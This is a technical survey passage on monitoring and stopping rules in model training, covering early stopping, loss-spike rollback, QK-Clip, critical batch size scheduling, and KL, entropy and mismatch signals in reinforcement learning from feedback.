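| PQ_3 | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |

The slowest of these four rules gives about 4% lower test error than the fastest but takes four times as long. Training with PQ_3 lasted on average about three times as long as needed to reach the model it returned.

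The GL rules did particularly badly on a problem about buildings. Prechelt had split one version of that dataset chronologically instead of at random, so the held-out and test examples came from different periods. This is closer to real use, where a model is applied to data from a later period than the data it was trained on.

Held-out loss can also be the wrong quantity to watch. It often differs from the measure that users care about, and *Don't stop me now* (2026) points out that this mismatch carries over to the validation criterion and so affects which checkpoint the developer keeps. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 held-out examples right, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on those and 0.3 on the other ten, for an average loss of 0.32. Later it gets 92 right, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.95 on those and 0.01 on the other eight. Its average loss has risen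 to 0.42, so a rule based on loss would discard the more accurate model.

*A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) tested early stopping based on held-out loss in networks that predict which of several events will happen to a patient and when. On METABRIC, a breast-cancer dataset, early stopping made the DeepHit network slightly better at ranking patients than training for a fixed 300 epochs did. But it generally made predictions worse, especially for another network, DeSurv. Early stopping also affected which settings the benchmark selected for each network, so stopping too soon may not explain the whole decline in performance.

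### Stopping without held-out data

Holding out examples for validation leaves fewer for training, which matters when data are scarce. *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues, 2017) proposed a stopping rule that uses only the gradient, the list of numbers that shows how the loss would change with each parameter. At the parameters that minimize the loss over all possible examples, the gradient over all those examples is zero, but the gradient on the training data isn't, because those data are only a sample. Once the training gradient is as small as sampling noise alone would make it, further training mostly fits noise, so the rule stops training.

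For a batch of m examples and a model with D parameters, the rule is to stop when

1 − (m ÷ D) × Σ (g_k² ÷ s_k²) > 0, summing over all parameters k

Here g_k is the gradient for parameter k, averaged over the batch, and s_k² is the variance of that gradient across individual examples. If the true gradient is zero, g_k² averages s_k² ÷ m, so the left side averages zero. If the squared gradients are four times as large as noise alone would make them, the left side is −3 and training continues. Measuring the variances adds about 25% to the computation needed for the gradient.

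Mahsereci and colleagues found cases in which each method failed to stop training at the right time. For a breast-cancer classifier with 200 examples, they held out 60 for the usual method. The held-out loss kept falling throughout, so that method never triggered a stop. The gradient rule let the model train on all 200 examples, stopped at a reasonable point, and produced a lower test loss than the other model ever reached. On handwritten digits, they could hold out 10,000 images, and the held-out loss triggered a stop at almost exactly the right point. The gradient rule stopped too early when each update used the full training set, with a test loss of 0.12 against 0.09. With small batches, it did at least as well as the held-out loss at all three learning rates they tried.

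On a dataset of company web pages, the gradient rule again stopped somewhat early but produced the better model, because it had 25% more training data. These results mix the effect of the stopping rule with that of the extra data. A fairer comparison would be with a method that uses a held-out set to find a good stopping time and then retrains on all the data, as Prechelt recommends for real applications. The second run takes little compute for small networks.

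The gradient rule also assumes that the model generalises better at some point during training than it would at convergence. When Mahsereci and colleagues chose starting weights from which a model could not overfit, the rule still stopped training and left the model undertrained.

*Channel-Wise Early Stopping without a Validation Set via NNK Polytope Interpolation* (2021) also objected that the gradient rule needs tuning and that its statistics do not carry over to optimisers with *momentum*, which combine the current gradient with earlier ones. An *optimiser* is the algorithm that turns gradients into updates, and most large models use one with momentum. The paper instead estimates generalisation separately for each channel of the network by leaving out training examples one at a time. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) addresses datasets with wrong labels,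 where a held-out set drawn from the same data would contain wrong labels too. The case for gradient statistics still rests mainly on the small experiments of 2017.

These rules are less useful for large language models, which usually train on most of their pretraining text only once, so held-out loss tends to keep falling until the planned data run out. The more urgent danger is that training suddenly breaks down.

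### Loss spikes, rollback and skipped batches

A *loss spike* is a sudden jump in training loss during an otherwise smooth run. It serves as a proxy for the quality of the finished model, and the developer has to judge whether the run will recover without intervention. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can reduce benchmark scores to the level of random guessing.

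*K2-V2* (2025), a report on an openly documented language model, flags a spike when the loss has a z-score above 5, or more than five standard deviations above normal. If the loss normally averages 2.00 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the limit is 2.10. The team rolled back only when a flagged spike was also wide. Waiting to see how wide a spike is reduces false alarms, but the harm has already begun by the time the developer acts.

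Teams respond to spikes in different ways. According to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on adjusting batch size during training, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model had roughly 20 spikes. The team went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch that had triggered it. The team that trained Meta's OPT models lowered the learning rate before restarting. The Ling software skips the update immediately, without a rollback, and returns the data to later batches at random so that it isn't discarded. If the spike persists, the software also lowers the learning rate. The Ling report supports this method with a smoother training-loss curve, but skipping high-loss updates could smooth the curve even if the final model were no better.

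Skipping a batch makes most sense if the batch caused the spike, but the explanations in two papers don't support treating a spike mainly as a sign of bad data. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tested this on a 162-million-parameter model by skipping any batch whose loss was more than 7 standard deviations from the average of a rolling 1,000-step window and restoring the optimiser's earlier state. The spikes came back later, while a second run with the same configuration but a different seed had none. The paper concludes that the parameters and the optimiser's state cause the spikes, so removing single batches only postpones the problem. *Every FLOP Counts* attributes spikes to interactions between the data and the optimiser's state, in which case skipping a batch might help for a while.

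We still lack a controlled comparison of rolling back and waiting that starts from copies of the same checkpoint. Public records would at least let others replay the trigger rules. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the successor to K2-V2, comes with logs from 58 training runs and 380 checkpoints. Outsiders could use them to count how many flagged spikes disappeared without intervention.

Some spikes may be avoidable. *Spike No More* (2023) derived two conditions from a bound on the size of the gradients, and met them by starting with small weights inside each layer and scaling up the vectors that represent the input tokens. Models that met both conditions had no spikes and could be trained at higher learning rates. These measures need no trigger, but they must be in place before the run starts.

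### The attention-logit trigger in Kimi K2

A better trigger would fire before the loss rises. Moonshot AI's report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes one based on *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different tokens. Each layer contains several attention *heads*. A head multiplies each token's representation by two weight matrices, W_q and W_k, to obtain a *query* and a *key*. The *logit* for two tokens is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function turns the logits into weights that add up to 1. If one logit is much larger than the others, nearly all the weight goes to a single token.

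Moonshot wanted to use Muon, an optimiser with which a model learns more per token than with the usual AdamW. But when Moonshot used Muon to train a test model with 53 billion parameters, the largest logits quickly passed 1,000. According to the report, logits that large usually lead to loss spikes and sometimes to complete failure. A logit depends on the product of two weight matrices, and both can grow during training, so if both double, the logit quadruples.

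The remedy, QK-Clip, checks each head separately after every update. Let S be the head's largest logit in the current batch and τ the threshold, which was 100 for Kimi K2. If S > τ, the rule for an ordinary attention head is

γ = τ ÷ S, W_q ← √γ × W_q, W_k ← √γ × W_k

If S is 125, γ is 0.8 and its square root is about 0.894, so both matrices shrink by about 10.6%. The logit that was 125 becomes 125 × 0.894 × 0.894 = 100, apart from any change due to the update itself. Heads below the threshold don't change. The check adds little computation because the model has already calculated the logits.

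Kimi K2 uses multi-head latent attention, a variant in which each logit is the sum of a content part and a position part. All heads share the position keys, so scaling those keys for one head would disturb the others. QK-Clip therefore multiplies the content queries and content keys by √γ each, multiplies the position queries by γ, and leaves the shared position keys unchanged. If the logit of 125 consists of 90 from content and 35 from position, these become 72 and 28, which add up to 100.

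Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. In the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the heads crossed the threshold of 100 at least once. The largest logit then fell below 100 by itself, so the rule no longer had any effect. That decline is more informative than the earlier readings of 100, because the rule had capped the logit at that value.

To check for side effects, Moonshot trained two models with 3 billion parameters, one with QK-Clip at a much stricter threshold of 30 and one without it. Their loss curves were almost the same, and tests on downstream tasks showed no statistically significant harm. This is good evidence that clipping was safe at that size, but little evidence about whether it prevents spikes. Moonshot did not train the full model without QK-Clip, so nobody knows how many spikes it prevented. The evidence does not reach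 the highest of the four levels described earlier, which requires comparing whole runs.

### Other tests of the logit trigger

*DriveZero* (2026) compares training a model for self-driving cars with and without QK-Clip. The training loss spiked only without it. The threshold was 1,000, ten times Moonshot's. The clipped model also lost very little accuracy when its developers ran it in a less precise number format.

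A threshold that suits one model can cause false alarms in another. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) studied a model learning from a copy of itself. Using a threshold of 100 would have rescaled about 27 heads whose logits were large by design, even though the largest logit stayed within 1% of its original value throughout training. The baseline therefore used a separate threshold for each head, set at 1.1 times that head's largest logit in the first ten steps.

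Clipping was unnecessary there, and it was harmful with the paper's own optimiser, which uses the difference between the teacher and student copies' weights. Clipping a head by a factor of 0.90 created a difference of 1.9% of the matrix's norm (its overall size), compared with 0.1–0.3% from learning, so most of the optimiser's input came from clipping. Scaling the teacher in the same way removed this offset.

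Normal attention logits are weak evidence that the rest of the network is stable, because they only reflect the query and key weights. In a small language model trained at a high learning rate, *Musec* (2026) found that QK-Clip partly restrained those weights, while weights elsewhere in the network remained unusually large.

The strongest evidence for a logit trigger comes from a test of QK-Guard. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this system on models with deliberate numerical faults. Many developers train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that is fast but rounds heavily. Rounding errors in one part of the attention calculation made all six runs of a small GPT-2 model collapse within 1,400 steps. Deliberate errors outside attention also made the query weights grow out of control.

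To test whether this growth caused the collapse, they removed the component of every update along the three dominant directions of the query and key weights. None of the four runs collapsed. When they instead removed an equal amount in other directions, the weights still grew out of control, and two of the four runs collapsed within the same schedule. The logits therefore reflect part of what causes the collapse.

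When the logits cross a threshold, QK-Guard switches on *QK normalisation*, which rescales the queries and keys to a standard size. No run with QK-Guard failed, while the corresponding runs without it did. Cutting the learning rate at the same moment instead did not prevent failure, so the choice of intervention mattered as well as the trigger.

But QK normalisation from the first step worked just as well. On the plain GPT-2 model, the final losses with the guard were within 0.03 of those with permanent normalisation, and training didn't collapse within 60,000 steps under either method. A trigger is therefore useful here only if permanent normalisation has some drawback that the developer wants to avoid. Xie and colleagues also expect their method to miss faults that act after the last attention layer.

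Moonshot had a practical reason to prefer clipping, since ordinary QK normalisation did not fit its variant of attention. Researchers have since proposed alternatives:

- *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) adapts normalisation to that variant. In runs with 400 million parameters, the logits stayed lower than with QK-Clip and the gradient had fewer large spikes.
- *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) limits how fast logits change instead of how large they are. It reports better results than QK-Clip, but only in runs of 5,000 steps on one model design.
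- *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) traces logit growth in its model to the combination of Muon with a normalisation that covers a whole layer at once. Normalising each head separately consistently suppressed the growth.

### The gradient noise scale

The remaining trigger helps developers train faster. A larger *batch*, the set of examples used for one update, gives a more accurate gradient and lets more processors work in parallel. Beyond some size, however, the extra accuracy helps less than the additional updates that smaller batches would allow with the same data. The *critical batch size* is the largest batch that reaches about the same loss as smaller batches from the same amount of data. Finding it by trial and error requires training the model many times.

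McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, proposed estimating it from the *gradient noise scale*:

B_simple = tr(Σ) ÷ |G|²

Here G is the true gradient, |G|² is its squared length, and tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of its components across single examples. If gradients from different examples point in very different directions, the noise scale is large and averaging over many examples helps. A developer can estimate |G|² and tr(Σ) from gradients at two batch sizes, because the average squared length of a gradient from B examples is |G|² + tr(Σ) ÷ B. Suppose this average is 641 for single examples and 11 for batches of 64. Solving the two equations gives tr(Σ) = 640 and |G|² = 1, so the noise scale is 640 ÷ 1 = 640 examples.

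McCandlish and colleagues compared the estimate with full training runs on many tasks. It predicted the critical batch size to within about an order of magnitude, across tasks where that size ranged from 20 to over 10 million. That is accurate enough to choose between a batch of a thousand and one of a million, but too rough to decide when to double the batch.

### Measuring the critical batch size by branching a run

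The derivation assumes plain gradient descent and a loss that curves equally in every direction, and neither assumption holds for language-model training. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, therefore measured the critical batch size directly on OLMo, a family of open language models. They trained several copies of a checkpoint for 2 billion tokens each, multiplying the batch size by a different factor k and the learning rate by √k for each copy. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose smoothed loss was no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller batch size.

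This assumes that a branch that has caught up after 2 billion tokens will not fall behind later. The tolerance of 0.01 was also arbitrary, as they acknowledge.

In the models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the critical batch size started near zero, grew rapidly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each. The gradient noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude. An estimate a thousand times too low would have recommended a batch of about 4 documents. The noise scale also followed a different course over training in the 7-billion model, so multiplying it by a constant would not fix it. Even a high correlation would have been insufficient here, because a developer who sets a batch size needs the right number. (In another setting, *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) found that the noise-scale estimate had little correlation with the best batch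 size.)

Merrill and colleagues then proposed doubling the batch size and multiplying the learning rate by √2 when the critical batch size exceeds twice the current batch size. They applied this rule to a new 1-billion-parameter run, using their earlier measurements to decide when to double the batch. The batch grew from 1,024 to 2,048 documents after 168 billion tokens and to 4,096 after 503 billion. Pretraining ended at 608 billion tokens, and a 50-billion-token mid-training stage followed, during which the learning rate fell to zero.

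At a constant batch size of 1,024, the number of steps is proportional to 658. With the schedule, it is proportional to 168 + 335 ÷ 2 + 105 ÷ 4 + 50 ÷ 4, or about 374, which means 43% fewer steps.

| Batch size | Steps saved | Loss after pretraining | Loss after mid-training | Task error after mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 0% | 2.6057 | 2.5486 | 0.9999 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 43% | 2.5891 | 2.5433 | 1.0076 |
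| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.5962 | 2.5506 | 1.0193 |

The last column shows task error, which measures how poorly each model predicts the correct answers to standard test questions, so lower is better. The schedule had the lowest loss but slightly higher task error than the small batch. The three final losses differ by at most 0.0073, which is below the 0.01 threshold for no difference in the branching experiment. By that standard, even the large batch did no lasting harm to the loss, and only the task error suggests that it did any harm. Each method was run only once, so differences of this size could also come from the seed.

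The result supports increasing the batch size during training, but it does not test a live trigger, because the new run followed a timetable and no run used the noise scale to set its batch size. Direct measurement also takes a fair amount of compute. For the 1-billion-parameter model, eight of the checkpoints had eight branches each, totaling 128 billion tokens, about a fifth of the pretraining run they were meant to speed up. This would matter less if measurements on a small model could set the timetable for a large one, which is plausible because the curves at the two sizes are similar.

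### Follow-ups in 2026

*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also found a benefit from increasing the batch size during training. Over 500 billion tokens, increasing the batch from 2 million to 6 million tokens gave a lower training loss and better downstream results than a constant 4 million. Raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, as Merrill and colleagues did, brought no improvement. According to the paper, a higher learning rate increases the gradient noise and cancels the benefit of the larger batch. This schedule also followed preset token counts.

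*Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) comes closer to a trigger. It assumes that the variance of the gradient at step t is at most

c² × d_t^a + g²

where d_t is the distance of the parameters from their starting values, and c, a and g are constants that the developer estimates from noise measurements. As the parameters move away from their starting point, the scheduler chooses a larger batch to keep the noise near a target level. It only allows the initial batch size times a power of two, because changing the batch too often can be costly on a large cluster.

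Increasing the batch size can also set off triggers based on loss spikes. *COPUS* reports spikes just after such increases and attributes them to the Adam optimiser, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size. When the batch size and learning rate rise together, that estimate lags for a few steps and the updates are too large. The spikes were all narrow and disappeared without intervention, but a rule that rolled back training based on spike height alone could have treated them as failures and undone the increase in batch size.

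## Can KL divergence, entropy or behaviour counts tell when to correct reinforcement learning?

Held-out error is a good trigger in supervised training because it estimates the quantity the developer cares about. Reinforcement learning from human preferences has no such check, because even on new prompts the developer can only score answers with the reward model, and that score often keeps rising after the answers have started to get worse. Developers therefore also watch statistics that don't come from the reward, such as how far the policy has moved from its starting point (KL divergence), how varied its outputs are (entropy) and what it does during an attempt (behaviour counts).

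### KL divergence

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence of a policy π from a reference model π₀ is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) × log(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)), summing over all possible outputs y

Suppose the reference model begins half its answers with a list and half with a sentence, while the trained policy begins 90% of them with a list. For this one choice, the KL divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.37 *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.51 instead of 0.37, so KL divergence isn't a distance in the strict sense.

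Training software estimates the KL divergence by sampling answers from the policy and averaging log π(y) − log π₀(y), because summing over every possible 300-word answer is infeasible. Each answer's log ratio is a sum over its tokens, so a long answer can reach tens of nats even if each token's probability has shifted only a little.

### The overoptimisation curve

Tracking how true quality changes over a run takes more human ratings than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, called the *gold reward*, as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and trained policies to score well on the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the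 gold reward rose and then fell, which they call *overoptimisation*.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold reward closely followed

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the smaller reward model. A larger β makes the curve turn down sooner. The slope of the curve is α − β × log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The gold reward therefore peaks at

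d = exp(α/β − 1)

With α = 1 and β = 0.3, the peak is at d of about 10.3, which is a KL divergence of about 106 nats. The trigger rule is then to stop training at that point.

A developer can estimate α and β from a few gold measurements early in the run. Dividing the formula by d gives R/d = α − β × log d, a straight line in log d, so two checkpoints are enough in principle. Suppose the repair company's raters measure a gain of 1.58 at 4 nats and 2.59 at 25 nats. Then R/d falls from 0.79 to 0.52 as log d rises from 0.69 to 1.61, which gives β = 0.3 and α = 1. If the second measurement were 5% too low, the calculated stopping point would move from 106 nats to about 68.

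Such errors reduce the reward less than one might expect, because the curve is flat near its peak. Overestimating β by 10% moves the stopping point to about 58 nats and loses only about 4% of the reward, while underestimating it by 10% moves the stopping point to about 223 nats and loses about 9%. A developer who is unsure of β should therefore stop early.

Gao and colleagues also report several findings that affect how a developer can use the threshold:

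- With the same reward model, policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A developer might therefore measure the curve on a small policy and apply the threshold to a larger one.
- The threshold doesn't carry over between methods. *Best-of-n* sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers uses only about 10 nats, whereas reinforcement learning uses far more for a similar gain.
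- The usual penalty on KL divergence acted much like early stopping. It made the gold reward level off sooner but didn't raise the gold reward at any given KL divergence. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.
- Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

The last of these findings makes the KL trigger look less useful. If d grows in proportion to the step number, a run that reaches 25 nats at step 200 will reach 106 nats at about step 412, and the company could schedule the correction for that step in advance. A KL trigger improves on a fixed schedule only if the growth rate of d varies, for example after a change of learning rate.

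### Later tests of the curve

*Direct preference training* trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three such methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold reward. The same formula fitted the results with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well as the formula did. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the curve rises and then falls than that it includes a logarithm.

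With loose limits on KL divergence, the models performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. Training loss had little relation to quality, so watching it would not have helped a developer find this peak. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. But the largest model hardly overoptimised under one of the three methods, so stopping it at a KL limit would have been unnecessary in that case.

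A reward model trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much more in a simplified model, in which the gold rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed. They prove that the gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards, and p is the share of answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, raising it further can't raise the bound but still increases the risk of overoptimisation. K should therefore grow with the logarithm of M, rising by only about 2.3 nats for ten times as many comparisons.

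They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller reward models and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97–99% of the variation. These experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of the reference model's answers, which produce much less KL divergence than reinforcement learning does. With 90,000 comparisons, the formula gives a limit of at most 12 nats, far below the 106 in the example above. The result is therefore more useful for adjusting an existing limit when the amount of data changes than for choosing one.

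Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied judges that give their verdicts as text. They trained story-writing policies against such judges and used a larger judge, trained on Reddit votes, as the gold standard. They reported quality as Elo ratings, where the difference between two ratings implies how often one side would win.

In one run, the policy and its training judge each had 4 billion parameters, and the judge reasoned in writing before each verdict. A trigger set to fire when the reward fell would not have fired between steps 320 and 460, because the policy's rating by this judge rose from 1808 to 1972. Over the same steps, its rating by the gold judge fell from 803 to 502. The later policy would beat the earlier one about 72% of the time according to the training judge, but about 15% of the time according to the gold judge.

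This is a single run, and gold ratings could change a lot within ten steps. Between steps 450 and 460, this policy's rating fell from 577 to 502, while the rating of a policy whose judge had no special training rose from 414 to 542. No human readers confirmed that the stories got worse. The gold judge also comes from the same model family as the other judges. Its ratings are on a separate scale, so only the directions of the two changes are comparable. Still, Gao and colleagues' curve predicts this direction.

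The study offers less support for a KL threshold. Raychev and colleagues smoothed some of the KL readings before saving them and did not derive a safe limit from them. When they varied the strength of the penalty, the weakest penalty produced the best stories by the gold rating. The rating peaked at 1122 with a KL of about 0.89 nats under the weakest penalty, and at 357 with a KL of about 0.06 nats under the strongest. A tight KL limit would have prevented most of the improvement. Correcting at a fixed training step would also have required a different step for each model, since a policy with 8 billion parameters peaked at around step 130 and one with 4 billion at around step 320.

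### Distance without direction

KL divergence measures how much the outputs have changed, but not whether they have improved or worsened. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes increase it without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially.

Suppose the repair chatbot comes to prefer one of two synonyms 90% of the time instead of 50%, at 100 places in an average answer. Each place adds 0.37 nats of KL divergence, for a total of 37 nats, though no reader would mind the change. Now suppose 1% of questions concern gas leaks, and the starting model told people to leave the house in 99% of its answers to these, while the trained policy does so in only 1%. This change adds 4.5 nats on those questions but only 0.045 nats averaged over all questions, about 1/800 of the divergence from the harmless synonym change.

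KL divergence is still worth keeping as a coarse limit, because a policy that has barely moved can't have become much worse on average. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the argument that limits the gain to σ√(2K) limits the loss to the same amount. At 0.02 nats, the average gold reward can fall by at most a fifth of a standard deviation. At 106 nats, the bound is more than 14 standard deviations, which rules out practically nothing. A loose limit therefore only tells the developer that the policy has left the range in which they have checked the reward model. (A later section covers stopping rules with stronger guarantees.)

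If the company calculates KL divergence separately for sensitive subjects, averaging is less likely to hide a large change in one of them. A value of 4.5 nats on the gas questions would stand out if similar questions normally had a value of 0.5. A rater would still have to judge whether the change was harmful.

### Policy entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are and needs no reference model. At each token it is

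H = −Σ p(v) × log p(v), summing over the possible next tokens v

The entropy H is 0.69 nats when two tokens are equally likely, 0.33 when their probabilities are 90% and 10%, and zero when one token is certain. The software averages H over all the tokens in the rollouts.

Entropy matters most in training on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the policy always gives the same answer to a problem, all the scores are equal and provide no training signal.

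Cui and colleagues trained eleven open models from four families and found the same pattern throughout, according to *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). Entropy collapsed early while accuracy rose. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the policies had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gain. Validation performance R followed

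R = −a × exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants that the researchers fit to each run. At zero entropy R equals b − a, so a developer could estimate from the early part of a run how well it will end, and abandon it if the forecast is poor. The formula also fits the two percentages. For a policy that starts at 0.35 nats, it puts 76% of the gain at the point where 73% of the entropy has gone.

But both series have a steady trend, so the fit can't show whether keeping entropy higher would improve the result. That requires interventions, which Cui and colleagues based on an approximation for how one update changes the entropy at a token:

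change in H ≈ −Cov(log p(v), change in the logit of v)

The covariance is positive when the update strengthens tokens that were already likely. With two tokens at 90% and 10%, raising the likely token's logit by 0.1 lowers the entropy by about 0.02, and raising the unlikely token's logit by the same amount increases it by about as much. A small share of tokens with very high covariance caused most of the decline in entropy, so the interventions target only those tokens. *Clip-Cov* leaves a few of them out of the update, and *KL-Cov* penalises changes in their probabilities. According to the *Recipe* page of verl, an open-source training library, these methods beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% on a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% on a 32-billion-parameter one.

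Clip-Cov and KL-Cov apply a trigger rule to individual tokens at every update. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a rule for the whole run, which adjusts an entropy bonus to keep average entropy above a threshold. One version set the threshold at 0.3657, the model's entropy on 1,000 random training prompts before training began.

In his handbook, Verma reports less success with an entropy bonus when training an agent to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Without entropy control, the agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. A large bonus made the outputs incoherent, and a smaller one never settled. With Clip-Cov, entropy declined only slowly, from about 0.73 to 0.64, but the answers later deteriorated anyway, so a healthy entropy reading was not enough to show that the agent was still improving.

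### When entropy misleads

In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) compared six reinforcement-learning methods on models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Entropy did not predict which method would do best. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training, which would have set off an alarm for near-zero entropy in both of its runs, yet the two models still solved 61% and 71% of a set of mathematics problems. On the smaller model, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and the highest average accuracy, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and was less accurate. Each method had only one run per model size, so the exact rankings may be due to chance.

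They explain why average entropy is ambiguous. Let p be the share of answers that are correct. Then

average entropy = p × (entropy in correct answers) + (1 − p) × (entropy in wrong answers)

At the end of all 12 runs, policies were less certain in their wrong answers than in their correct ones. If entropy stayed at 0.2 in correct answers and 0.5 in wrong ones while accuracy rose from 40% to 70%, average entropy would fall from 0.38 to 0.29. A trigger that fires after a 20% drop would then interrupt the run, even though the policy had only learned to solve more problems.

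A developer can fix this by plotting entropy separately for correct and wrong answers and setting the alarm on the correct ones. This takes almost no extra work, because the program that checks the answers has already sorted them. Even then, a decline may only mean that the policy has settled on one way of wording the same solution. Yu and colleagues grouped correct answers by strategy to find out whether models had lost whole methods of solution. They found some narrowing in every trained model they could assess, but only exploratory evidence that it reduced the range of problems the models could solve given many attempts. Grouping answers this way requires another model and human checks, so it makes more sense as a follow-up after an alarm than as the trigger.

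Entropy can also change because of training settings, regardless of what the policy has learned. Many algorithms use *clipping*, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that changing these limits moved entropy even when the rewards were random, so the policy had nothing to learn. An entropy threshold based on earlier runs may therefore be wrong if the clipping limits change.

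Verma's records include both false alarms and missed failures. In one comparison, a method called GSPO reached about four times the accuracy of ordinary GRPO with lower entropy. In another project, a coding agent remained stable for 146 steps without learning anything. He recommends reading entropy together with validation accuracy and the spread of rewards.

### When two programs disagree about probabilities

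Most large training systems use one program to generate rollouts quickly and another to calculate the updates. The two programs load the same parameters but assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to differences in low-level code, numerical precision and the order of additions. Order matters because computers round the result of each addition. In the bfloat16 format, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258.

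The mismatch for one token is the difference between the two log-probabilities, δ = log p_train − log p_rollout. It is close to zero for most tokens but can reach about 1 for a few, where one program gives the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other does. The training program then updates the policy using answers that its own version of the policy would have produced with different probabilities.

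*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested whether a mismatch between the rollout program's probabilities and the training program's can by itself ruin a run. The researchers built a rollout program, VeXact, whose probabilities match the training program's exactly. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model once with VeXact and once with vLLM, a standard rollout program. The vLLM run began to deteriorate after step 280, and its validation score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached 0.534. Since the rollout program was the only difference, this is good evidence that the mismatch caused the collapse.

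The same study shows that KL divergence can miss the problem. In one run with GRPO on a smaller model, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while the KL divergence between the policies before and after each update stayed nearly flat for 700 steps. This KL divergence measures the size of each update, not the distance from the starting model. A large gradient spike also came only later. The reward was the earliest of these signals because a program checked the answers. In the story-writing run, where the reward came from a learned judge, it was the only signal that kept looking good.

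The mismatch has an advantage as a warning of collapse because it is an established cause, not just a correlate. But it can rise for more than one reason. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the numerical difference, which stays roughly constant during training, from *policy lag*. Lag arises because the rollouts come from slightly older parameters, and it grows with the size of the updates. A developer can measure the numerical difference before the run by giving both programs the same parameters and answers. An increase during the run then suggests lag, and a lower learning rate or fresher rollouts may help.

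The developer should log the largest δ in each batch as well as the average, because the average hides the few extreme tokens. Rolling back is a poor response to a numerical mismatch, since the resumed run would use the same two programs. The developer can instead make the programs agree, which slows generation somewhat, or give less weight to the tokens on which they differ most.

### Search steps before a collapse

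An agent's behaviour can also change before its reward does. Verma's search agent decides how many times to search and read before answering. He reports that this number rose sharply about 15 training steps before the reward fell. His rule is to save a checkpoint immediately when the number exceeds 1.5 times its normal level, and then lower the learning rate or turn on Clip-Cov.

The explanation is plausible because the reward depends only on how an attempt ended, while the number of searches shows that the agent has lost its strategy and started searching aimlessly. But the lead time of 15 steps is only 45 minutes at the repair company's three minutes per step. That is long enough for software to save a checkpoint and change a setting, but not for raters to judge 500 answers.

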